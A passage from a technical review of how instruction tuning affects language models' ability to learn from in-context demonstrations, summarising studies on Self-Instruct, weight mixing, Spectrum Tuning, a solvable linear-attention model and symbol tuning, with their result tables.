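A cleaner test would give GPT-3 demonstrations before and after Self-Instruct, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The nearest substitute is by Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Specialization*. They had base models write 5,000 training examples about biomedicine or finance, starting from 80 or 90 human-made seeds, and then trained each model on its own examples. The training prompts contained no demonstrations. Average scores over ten datasets in each field were:

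| Model and field | No demonstrations | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B, biomedicine, before | 25.2 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| MPT-30B, biomedicine, after | 36.6 | 42.3 | 48.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, finance, before | 19.3 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, finance, after | 33.9 | 37.8 | 46.0 |

In biomedicine, the gain from five demonstrations rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points after training. Kang and colleagues conclude that training improved in-context learning. The finance results don't support this, since the gain there fell slightly, from 13.8 to 12.1 points. But the tuned model still scored well above the untuned one with five demonstrations, so on average training did no damage.

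Scores fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On FiNER-139, a test of picking out financial terms, training raised the zero-shot score from 10.2 to 14.8 but lowered the five-shot score from 44.3 to 35.6. The model also got worse, with and without demonstrations, at ConvFinQA, whose conversational questions require arithmetic on financial tables. Only about 2% of the generated examples resembled that task.

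The biomedical test was also rather favourable to the tuned model, because its demonstrations came from the same 80 seeds used as examples for generating the training data. The tuned model had therefore already been trained on similar text. Kang and colleagues also trained only a small add-on, equal to 0.28% of the model's parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. Training all of a model's weights on 52,000 varied instructions could change it more.

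The paper includes one result for broader self-generated data. Dromedary, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA after Self-Align, averaged 45.1 on the biomedical datasets with five demonstrations, compared with 43.9 for its base model. Without zero-shot scores, we can't tell whether Dromedary relied on the demonstrations more or less than the base model did, but general training on its own outputs didn't ruin its few-shot performance.

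### Mixing base and tuned weights

Released models offer more data, though they have usually also had preference training or reinforcement learning. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of 18 models on 21 few-shot datasets. The base version scored higher for nine models and lower for the other nine. Llama 2 70B lost the most, falling from 64.8 to 60.9 after tuning. The four Llama 2 and original Llama 3 models all did worse after tuning, while the five from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 all did better, so the effect may depend a good deal on how developers tune their models.

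The researchers also made models that lay between the two versions. If $W_B$ is the base model's weights and $W_I$ the tuned model's, the weights of the mixture are

$$W_\lambda=W_B+\lambda\,(W_I-W_B)$$

The experiments covered nine values of $\lambda$, from 0 for the base model to 1 for the tuned one. The best few-shot score always came from a value below 1, often around 0.5 or 0.6.

Chance could explain why the best value was below 1 for every model. If all nine values were equally good and the differences came from independent noise, this would happen with a probability of $(8/9)^{18}$, or about 12%. The size of the improvements is better evidence. For 15 of the 18 models, the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned version by more than half a point, and for Llama 3 8B it beat the better of the two by 2.5 points.

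The mixtures were worse at open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, the Llama 3 8B mixture's win rate was 15.8 percentage points lower than the tuned model's. The trade-off was milder for some large models. With $\lambda$ at 0.625, the Llama 2 70B mixture's few-shot score was 5.9% higher than the tuned model's, and its win rate was at most 1% lower.

İrsoy and colleagues didn't test the models on the datasets without demonstrations, so it's unclear whether the mixtures used demonstrations better, recovered knowledge that tuning had weakened, or gave shorter answers. Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, because the team scored many of the tasks by comparing the probabilities of fixed options.

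### Twenty attempts at each problem

Munjal and colleagues draw a different conclusion from mathematics, which is that tuned models depend more on demonstrations than base models do. These are their GSM8K scores, again with 20 attempts at each problem (pass@20):

| Model | Base, none | Base, eight | Tuned, none | Tuned, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 |
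| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

Eight demonstrations raised the tuned Kimi-K2's score by 28.2 points and lowered its base model's score by one point. Taken at face value, this would mean that tuning makes demonstrations more useful.

The 20 attempts were very different for the two kinds of model, however. For a base model, the researchers started each attempt with a different first token, which produced varied solutions. For a tuned model, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so the attempts must have been nearly identical. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 is

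$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

With $p=0.1$, this is 88%. A model that repeats one answer 20 times still has only a 10% chance.

The tuned models' zero-shot scores also look too low. Kimi-K2 solved 94.2% of the problems in Math-500, a much harder set, so it should have solved more than 67.6% of the grade-school problems. Munjal and colleagues asked the tuned models to give their reasoning and answers in JSON, but used a small separate model to extract the base models' answers. The demonstrations may mostly have helped the tuned models format their answers so that the grading program could read them.

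Munjal and colleagues also tested clinical calculations from the MedCalc benchmark. With one worked demonstration, the base model did better than its tuned version in seven of eight pairs, and Llama 3 70B scored 61.6 before tuning and 42.5 after. But varied guessing seems to account for much of the base models' advantage. On the diagnosis questions, the base Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 88%, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with about a trillion, scored 65%. The base models' zero-shot scores are also doubtful, because all eight models have identical scores under two different prompts. A fair comparison would use the same sampling for both versions, which they leave to future work.

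### When demonstrations make reasoning models worse

Reasoning models learn, mainly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In its 2025 report on R1, one of the first openly released models of this kind, DeepSeek wrote that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse. It advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving demonstrations. DeepSeek also changed several few-shot benchmarks to zero-shot because it thought the worked solutions in the prompts might hurt R1's performance.

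This doesn't show that R1 had lost the ability to learn from a prompt. R1 could already do mathematics and answer exam questions, so demonstrations could add little. A short worked solution could also lead it to reason less. Testing for that loss would require a task that the model can't do without the demonstrations, such as predicting how a particular person will answer a survey.

Newer models don't all share R1's problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-14B, which can also reason at length, both improved with demonstrations in the GSM8K test. But those gains don't contradict DeepSeek's finding if they came mostly from formatting. Whether demonstrations help a reasoning model probably depends on whether they add information it lacks.

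### Familiar skills and new information

The distinction between capability elicitation and in-context steerability accounts for many of these mixed results. Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on both. To test steerability, they built Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of the tasks, the model is given one person's earlier answers or ratings and has to predict the next one. In others, it has to draw numbers from an unfamiliar distribution or write more texts of a given kind.

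| Kind of task | Comparisons | Tuned version better | No significant difference | Tuned version worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Capability | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

The published counts add up to 75 and 23, so each row is missing one comparison, which hardly affects the overall pattern. Two of the seven improvements in steerability were on predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what developers tune models for. The tuned models were tested with three prompt layouts and only the best one counted, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain the losses.

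How much instruction tuning hurts depends heavily on the measure. In one task, the model sees up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicts another. Tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. A loss of 1.50 means that the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of $e^{-1.50}$, or 22%, and a loss of 4.10 means less than 2%. The tuned model was nearly as good at picking the answer, but far too confident when it was wrong.

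Accuracy is therefore the better guide to whether the demonstrations changed the model's answers, and it does decline, though often only slightly. The scores are also averaged over prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, with no zero-shot comparison, so a tuned model could score lower because it predicts people's opinions less well before seeing any examples, even if it learns just as much from each one.

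### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues then tried to train models to be more steerable. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model. Each training sequence has a description $z$ of a task, followed by many inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k$ from the same source in random order. The loss covers every output:

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_k\mid z,x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k\big)$$

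For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers. For each later output, it can lower its loss by learning from the earlier ones. MetaICL keeps only the last term of this sum, and ordinary zero-shot instruction tuning keeps only the first. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers left out the description and excluded the first output from the loss, so that the model had to work out the task from the examples.

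On tasks from sources not used in training, Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less, improving in three comparisons, declining in two and tying in ten. So the method mostly preserved the base model's steerability and produced better probability estimates. The resulting models were about as good as their base models on general capabilities, but usually worse than the ordinary tuned versions.

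Variations on the training help to show what causes the loss of steerability. The first two columns below are relative to Spectrum Tuning, and lower is better for loss. The last two count how many different valid answers the models gave in 100 attempts, averaged over 22 tasks such as generating items of a particular kind:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy | Valid answers, three demonstrations | Valid answers, description and three demonstrations |
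|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.99 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Released tuned version | 2.62 | 0.98 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Base, Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Base, trained on first outputs only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Released tuned version, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to Self-Instruct because it covers supervised training without demonstrations. This training didn't make the models less accurate, and their loss was lower than the base models'. Given both a description and demonstrations, they produced as many valid answers as before. They produced fewer only when they had to infer the task from demonstrations alone (33.0 compared with 37.2). The drop is small, and one would expect it from training that always supplies a description.

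However, the training data came from Spectrum Suite, where many different outputs can be right, while most instruction data gives one answer to each request. The experiment shows that leaving out demonstrations needn't do much harm, but it doesn't show that the Self-Instruct data would do as little harm.

The last row suggests that this weakening is reversible. Spectrum Tuning cut the released models' loss from 2.62 to 1.08 and doubled their number of valid answers. The earlier tuning probably made their ability to learn from examples harder to use without removing it.

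### Supervised tuning and information in the prompt

Other studies of supervised tuning look at facts in the prompt instead of demonstrations. Goyal and colleagues (summarised in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested models on passages that contradicted facts the models had memorised. During instruction tuning, the models relied more on the passage at first, and then less. A model could therefore do better or worse on this measure depending on when training stopped. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the decline to training examples whose answers the model already knows.

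*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on information supplied by the user. Marking those examples during training improved the models' performance on tasks that depend on such information. The same concern applies to the Self-Instruct data, where 44% of the instances have no input, although many of the rest require the model to read one.

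Using a fact from a passage is easier than working out a rule from several examples, and a model could get worse at one but not the other. But in both cases the prompt has to override what the model would otherwise predict.

### What one-sided training does

Dierking and colleagues trained models themselves, so they could compare supervised tuning with later methods. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. For each of six such value dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards either side. They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, a form of preference training called DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1.

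All three methods made the models harder to steer towards the other side. The researchers steered the models with instructions, such as telling them to put personal choice first, and gave no demonstrations. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides, so a model that always chose the same side would score zero. The loss of steerability grew as training went on and extended to topics absent from the training data. Supervised training alone brought Llama-3.1's score close to zero.

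The researchers also asked the models which answer matched a given view, without asking them to adopt it. Where steering failed, models usually failed this recognition test too. They much less often recognised the right answer but didn't give it, so refusal accounted for only a small part of the loss. After the researchers briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference.

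A model that fails the recognition test may still understand the opposing view. The test used the same two options as the training questions, and training had rewarded the model for picking one side whatever else the prompt contained. The model may have kept picking that side regardless of the new question. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, which supports this reading, though they got worse at that too with more training.

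Supervised training and reinforcement learning should differ more when the data is mixed. If 60% of the training answers take one side, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives that side a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point. In the version that Dierking and colleagues analyse, if every answer on one side earns at least $\Delta$ more reward than every answer on the other, the best policy satisfies

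$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{favoured side})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{other side})}\ \ge\ e^{\beta\Delta}\,\frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{favoured side})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{other side})}$$

where $\beta$ sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. With $\beta\Delta=5$, even odds become at least 148 to 1, so a small but consistent preference can all but eliminate the other side.

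Self-Instruct has no reward stage to amplify preferences in this way, and its data doesn't push every answer towards one side of a question, so its effect on steerability should be milder than in these experiments. The released models that Sorensen and colleagues tested had also been through later training, so their large losses can't be attributed to supervised tuning alone.

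## How training without examples can damage their use

Zero-shot training includes no demonstrations, so it can change the weights a model needs to learn from them without raising the training loss. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, show how this happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They start with a model that learns well from demonstrations, train it on one task without demonstrations, and calculate how its errors change.

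### A model with one layer

The model has to predict a number $y$ from a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, where

$$y=\theta\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

The weights $\theta$ define the task. Each demonstration is a pair $(x_i,y_i)$ produced with the same $\theta$. The inputs average zero, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they vary together.

The model is a single layer of linear attention. Its query and key matrices compare the current token with each token in the prompt to set how much weight each one gets. The value matrix sets what information those tokens pass on. Most language models apply a softmax to the weights, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step, which is why the model can be solved exactly. Lee and colleagues also merge the query and key matrices into one.

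For a test input $x$ after $n$ demonstrations, leaving out matrix entries that are zero in every solution below, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\big(v\cdot x_i+w\,y_i\big)\big(q+x_i^\top Q\,x\big)$$

The value matrix supplies $v$ and $w$, and the query-key matrix supplies $q$ and $Q$. The last term of the sum is the test input, with 0 in place of its unknown answer.

Pretraining covers many tasks, with $\theta$ drawn at random around zero and many demonstrations in each prompt. The best weights are then $v=0$, $q=0$, $w\approx1$ and $Q\approx\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives

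$$\hat y\approx\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$$

Without demonstrations the sum is empty, so the model predicts zero. Zero is the best prediction because $\theta$ is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. With many demonstrations, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Sigma\theta$, the two covariance matrices cancel, and the prediction approaches $\theta\cdot x$.

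In one dimension, suppose that $\theta$ is 3 and the inputs are always 1 or −1. For the demonstrations $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, multiplying the input by the output gives 3 each time. These products add up to 6, and dividing by $n+1=3$ gives an estimated slope of 2. With more demonstrations, the estimate approaches 3.

### Training on one task

Now suppose that training continues on a single task $\theta_0$, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Only the last term of the sum remains:

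$$\hat y=(v\cdot x)(q+x^\top Q\,x)$$

The right answer is $\theta_0\cdot x$. If training can change all the weights, it can match this exactly by setting $v=c\,\theta_0$ and $q=1/c$ for some positive number $c$, and $Q=0$. $Q$ has to be zero because otherwise the prediction would depend on the size of $x$ in a way that the right answer does not. But $Q$ compared each demonstration with the test input, so a perfect zero-shot fit removes the mechanism for learning from demonstrations.

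When demonstrations return to the prompt, the tuned model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\theta_0\cdot x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta_0\cdot x_i+y_i/c\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the right answer for $\theta_0$, but it is now divided by $n+1$. The other terms don't depend on the test input, and they average to zero. Adding demonstrations to the prompt therefore moves the prediction closer to zero, even on the task the model trained on.

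Lee and colleagues then froze the query-key matrix and trained only the value matrix. $Q$ stays at $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the zero-shot prediction contains the unwanted factor $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. This factor averages $d$ but varies from one input to the next. The best compromise is $v=\theta_0/(d+4)$, which leaves a small zero-shot error. With unlimited demonstrations from a task $\theta$, the prediction becomes

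$$\hat y=\Big(\frac{\theta_0}{d+4}+w\,\theta\Big)\cdot x$$

With $w=1$, the model learns the new task almost perfectly but adds a small amount of the old one to every answer.

Zero-shot training doesn't determine $w$, because $w$ only multiplies the answers in demonstrations. A loss on few-shot prompts from $\theta_0$ can therefore set $w$ without raising the zero-shot error. With unlimited demonstrations, the best value is $(d+3)/(d+4)$, which makes the two parts of the prediction add up to $\theta_0$. On any other task, their sum doesn't match the task, and the error is largest when the task is $-\theta_0$.

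With no noise, 16 numbers in each input, and $\theta_0^\top\Sigma\theta_0=1$, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the average squared errors are:

| Training | Zero-shot on $\theta_0$ | Few-shot on $\theta_0$ | Few-shot on $-\theta_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
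| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot losses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

We can check the last row by hand. Here $d+4$ is 20, so $v$ is $0.05\,\theta_0$ and $w$ is 0.95. On the opposite task, the model predicts $(0.05-0.95)\,\theta_0\cdot x$, or $-0.9\,\theta_0\cdot x$, when the answer is $-\theta_0\cdot x$. The prediction is off by a tenth, and the squared error is 0.01.

The opposite task resembles a test with flipped labels, since every answer has the wrong sign. The fully tuned model predicts zero on it, so it follows neither the old rule nor the new one. Instruction-tuned language models more often err by relying on what they learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested whether models answer in line with a belief stated in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned. Base models generally did so as much as their tuned versions or more, although the tuned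 Qwen3-8B did so 18.1% more than its base. The small constant pull towards $\theta_0$ after value-matrix tuning is closer to this reliance on earlier learning than the fully tuned model's zero predictions are.

### With a limited number of demonstrations

The few-shot errors in the table assume unlimited demonstrations. With realistic numbers, the differences are smaller. The same model gives these errors on $\theta_0$, taking $c=1$ for the fully tuned version and $w=1$ for the other two:

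| Demonstrations | Pretraining only | All weights tuned | Value matrix tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.25 | 4.71 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.02 | 0.19 |

With a single demonstration, the pretrained model does much worse than it would by predicting zero. Its weights suit long prompts, so it treats one noisy product as if it were a reliable average. It needs 15 demonstrations to match its own zero-shot error and 169 to beat the value-tuned model's zero-shot error.

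Language models often benefit from the first demonstration, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many a real prompt needs. Lee and colleagues note that the early rise in error may disappear if pretraining includes short prompts. The numbers are more useful for comparing the models. Tuning only the value matrix keeps the error close to the pretrained model's at every length, while the fully tuned model does not learn from the demonstrations, however many there are.

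### Tests on trained models

Lee and colleagues trained the one-layer model on regression tasks with five numbers per input, and its errors closely matched their formulas. Versions with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, behaved similarly.

They also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, using answers with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. Instead of changing the original matrices, they trained small additions to them. The training prompts had no demonstrations, except in the last row, which added a few-shot loss. These are some of the accuracies:

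| Matrices trained | Humanities, none | Humanities, seven | STEM, none | STEM, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Training all three matrices raised the zero-shot humanities score by 5.7 points and lowered the seven-shot score by 4.1. Demonstrations had raised the original model's score by 6.5 points, but they lowered the tuned model's score. The theory predicts this pattern, and a general loss of ability can't explain it, because the zero-shot score rose.

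The evidence that value-matrix tuning damages the use of examples is weaker. It raised the zero-shot score slightly more and lowered the seven-shot score by only 2.4 points, though this model also scored worse with demonstrations than without them. If the test's 1,000 questions were divided evenly among its four categories, each question was worth 0.4 points of its category's score, and chance could easily produce differences of a few points.

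The key matrix results also fit poorly with the theory that changing the query-key part causes the damage. Training only the key matrix lowered the seven-shot humanities score by just 1.1 points and raised the STEM score by 2.3. But it improved the zero-shot humanities score by only 2.8 points, so it may have changed the model less.

This model seems to have become worse at STEM questions in general, not at using demonstrations. Its seven-shot STEM score fell by 6.5 points, as the theory predicts, but its zero-shot score fell by 18.4. Demonstrations therefore helped it far more than they had helped the original model.

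A further test avoided skills that the model might already have practised. The model had to choose which of four ranges contained the number of words in an MMLU question. The original model got 26.7% right without demonstrations, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the model scored 47.8% after training only the value matrix and 46.6% after training all three matrices. Lee and colleagues treat this small difference as supportive but not conclusive.

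### Keeping demonstrations in the prompt

If the damage comes from training without demonstrations, further training with them should be less harmful. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, studied such a case in a one-layer model that keeps the softmax. The inputs come from a fixed set, and the model learns to find the demonstrations whose input matches the test input and give their answer. The share of attention that goes to the matching demonstrations is

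$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum e^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's score for the match and each $\beta$ is its score for one of the other inputs. With ten possible inputs, an $\alpha$ of 3 and $\beta$s of 0, the match gets 69% of the attention. If the $\beta$s rise to 1, it gets 45%.

Deng and colleagues then trained the model on a new set of inputs, with demonstrations still in every prompt. This kept raising $\alpha$ for the original inputs, while the $\beta$s could rise or fall depending on how the two sets were related, so the model could get better or worse at the original inputs. The two theories differ in other ways, including the softmax and the kind of change in the data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations. But in this model, training always relies on comparing the demonstrations with the test input, so nothing in training favors removing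 that comparison.

### Learning a format instead of losing a mechanism

Narrow training can also ruin a full-sized model's few-shot performance in a simpler way. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, to say whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions with one demonstration. After 300 training steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False".

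The model learned the format before it learned the task. To see what it was learning, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, which kept the format but removed any link between the sentences and the answers. At the start of training, the shuffled and correct labels changed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

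Wang, Si and colleagues used this order to reduce the damage by training in two stages. They first froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which absorbed most of the format. They then froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. For tasks with other formats, they removed the soft prompt. Models trained this way kept much more of their few-shot performance than models tuned in the usual way. When asked to summarise a report on Lewis Hamilton's win in the Italian Grand Prix, the original mT5 named the British Grand Prix and the model tuned in the usual way answered "True", but the model trained in two stages named the right race.

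A model that answers every question with "True" has stopped following the demonstration, but it may still be able to learn from one. A clash of formats between tasks can't explain the linear model's results, because that model only outputs numbers. It is also a less likely explanation in the Qwen experiment, where training and testing both used multiple-choice questions.

### From one task to thousands

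Lee and colleagues studied training on a single task, so applying their theory to Self-Instruct, which trains on 52,445 instructions, is an inference.

One condition clearly carries over, since Self-Instruct's training prompts contain no demonstrations.

It is much less certain that Self-Instruct creates the conflict that causes the damage. The linear model stores one task in its weights and can produce the right answer without comparing anything. A model trained with Self-Instruct has to use the instruction, and often a separate input, to produce the right answer, so training continues to reward attention to earlier parts of the prompt. This doesn't require the model to infer a rule from solved examples, but it could help preserve some of the mechanisms used to do so.

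The linear model also has only one comparison, which it must use for both kinds of prompt, whereas GPT-3 has many layers and attention heads. In the smaller models that Davidson and colleagues examined, instructions and demonstrations relied on different but overlapping heads, so training could improve the response to instructions without changing every head that demonstrations rely on.

The amount of training also matters. In the linear model, $v$ starts at zero, and until it changes, changing $q$ or $Q$ has no effect on the zero-shot prediction. The first step of gradient descent therefore changes only the value matrix, and the harm to $Q$ comes later. Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 for only two epochs, which may have limited the damage. OpenAI didn't disclose which weights its service updated, so it is unknown which row of the error table best matches their training.

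A partial loss seems more plausible than the complete loss in the linear model. It would also fit the experiments in which models trained on their own data kept most of their few-shot performance.

Models may keep the mechanism even when their performance clearly drops. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* tested whether chat models could find a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most did worse than their base models, but they largely recovered without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The template also shifted the models' attention away from the user's text. Directly increasing attention to that text raised the same model's recall to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its score on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic,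 from 46.2 to 45.8.

Self-Instruct used no chat template. GPT-3 could have learned to associate added words such as "Task:" with answering directly, but the layout of the training prompts varied, so leaving those words out of a later prompt might not restore the model's use of examples.

### Symbol tuning

One remedy is to train on prompts that the model can't answer without the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues did this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023) by removing the instructions and replacing the usual labels with arbitrary ones. "Positive" and "negative" might become "foo" and "bar" in one prompt and two unrelated numbers in the next. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, with labels drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters.

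In terms of the linear model, this is more like pretraining than like adding a few-shot loss for one task. The model can store the rule in its weights if the rule is always $\theta_0$, but if each prompt assigns the labels at random, storing any one assignment doesn't help, and the model has to infer the current one from the pairs.

The researchers applied the method to Flan-PaLM, using 22 classification datasets, and tested it on 11 others with four demonstrations per class. The arbitrary labels in the tests were new to the models. For the flipped-label test, they used the tasks with two labels and flipped the answer key along with the demonstrations, so a high score means that the model followed the flipped rule. These are the accuracies before and after symbol tuning:

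| Test | 8B | 62B | 540B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, with instruction | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary labels, no instruction | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 42.4 |
| Arbitrary labels, with instruction | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 42.4 |
| Arbitrary labels, no instruction | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 42.4 |
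| Flipped labels | 26.5 → 53.0 | 23.8 → 57.5 | 20.7 → 54.7 | 50 |

The gains were largest where the model had to learn from the pairs. With arbitrary labels and an instruction, Flan-PaLM-8B had done no better than guessing, but after symbol tuning it beat the 62-billion-parameter model that had not been symbol-tuned. Extra training doesn't explain this, because when the researchers instead continued ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps, the 8B model reached only 44.4 on that test and 26.3 on flipped labels.

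Wei, Hou and colleagues say that symbol tuning restores the ability to follow flipped labels that instruction tuning had weakened. The symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models on average, but their scores were only slightly above 50%, so they were far from reliable. If Flan-PaLM-540B ignored the flipped rule completely before symbol tuning, its accuracy on normal labels was 79.3%. If that accuracy didn't change, its score of 54.7% after symbol tuning means it followed the flipped rule on about 58% of the items.

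The method also helped on tasks where the model saw pairs of number lists and had to work out the operation that linked them, such as removing the last number. Flan-PaLM-8B's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 37.4%, and the 540B model's from 69.5% to 73.1%. On a set of tasks with strings of 0s and 1s, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17.6% to 32.9%. The training data contained only language classification, so these gains are better evidence of learning from demonstrations than the gains on foo/bar labels, which could come from learning only that any word can serve as a label.

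### What symbol tuning costs

The training that produced these gains also hurt the smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B. It lost 6 to 7 points with ordinary labels, and its score on BBH with worked reasoning in the prompt also fell considerably. Training on words as labels gave the best results on flipped labels, but for the 8B model it gave the worst results on ordinary ones. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that small models may learn to treat every label as arbitrary, even when its meaning would help.

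The larger models' scores on MMLU and BBH with demonstrations changed by about one point at most. Zero-shot MMLU scores fell by no more than 1.7 points at any size, which is within the normal variation for this test. For example, Flan-PaLM-8B's five-shot MMLU score fell from 49.5 to 47.2 and went back up to 49.0 during 2,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

The share of symbol-tuning data matters more for some abilities than for others. Models already did much better with arbitrary labels when it made up only 16% of the mixture, with ordinary instruction data as the rest, and they kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose. The variety of datasets also mattered, since training on only one or two helped with arbitrary labels but hurt performance with ordinary ones.

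If only one task matters, a simpler option is to train on that task with demonstrations in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* tested this on the same 11 datasets and on the reasoning task with "yes" and "no" swapped, where demonstrations alone had worked badly. Combining training with demonstrations worked much better on the swapped task, though the model needed some examples to learn the swap. This approach requires new training for every task.

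Symbol tuning has not been tested on GPT-3 after Self-Instruct, and the generated data would be hard to use for it. A two-class task needs at least five instances, two demonstrations per class and one to predict, but GPT-3 wrote an average of only 1.6 per instruction. Someone would first have to generate more instances for each classification task and check their labels. With only two demonstrations per class, a single wrong label could make the intended rule impossible to identify, though a few wrong labels among many demonstrations might do little harm.

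## How far the gains carry over to new kinds of instruction

An instruction can be new to a tuned model in several ways, and a model that copes with one kind of novelty may fail with another. Suppose the tuning data contains the seed task about sentiment. These are five ways to depart from it:

| What is new | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Classify the sentiment of the sentence into positive, negative, or mixed. |
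| The task | Rewrite the sentence so that it expresses the opposite sentiment. |
| The wording | Is the writer pleased, displeased or a bit of both? Reply "positive", "negative" or "mixed". |
| A constraint on the output | Classify the sentiment of the sentence, and explain your choice without using any word twice. |
| The subject domain | Classify the sentiment of the patient's comment on a drug into positive, negative, or mixed. |
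| The language | Indiquez si le sentiment de la phrase est positif, négatif ou mitigé. |

"New" here means absent from the tuning data. The base model may well have met something similar in pretraining.

Tests don't always make clear whether a model is handling new tasks or only new instructions. Kung and Peng point out that FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions divide their data into tasks, so researchers can keep whole tasks out of training. Data like Alpaca's isn't divided this way, so a test on user-style instructions shows that a model can handle instructions it hasn't seen, but the tasks behind them may be familiar. Self-Instruct was tested both on tasks kept out of training and on user-style instructions.

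### New tasks

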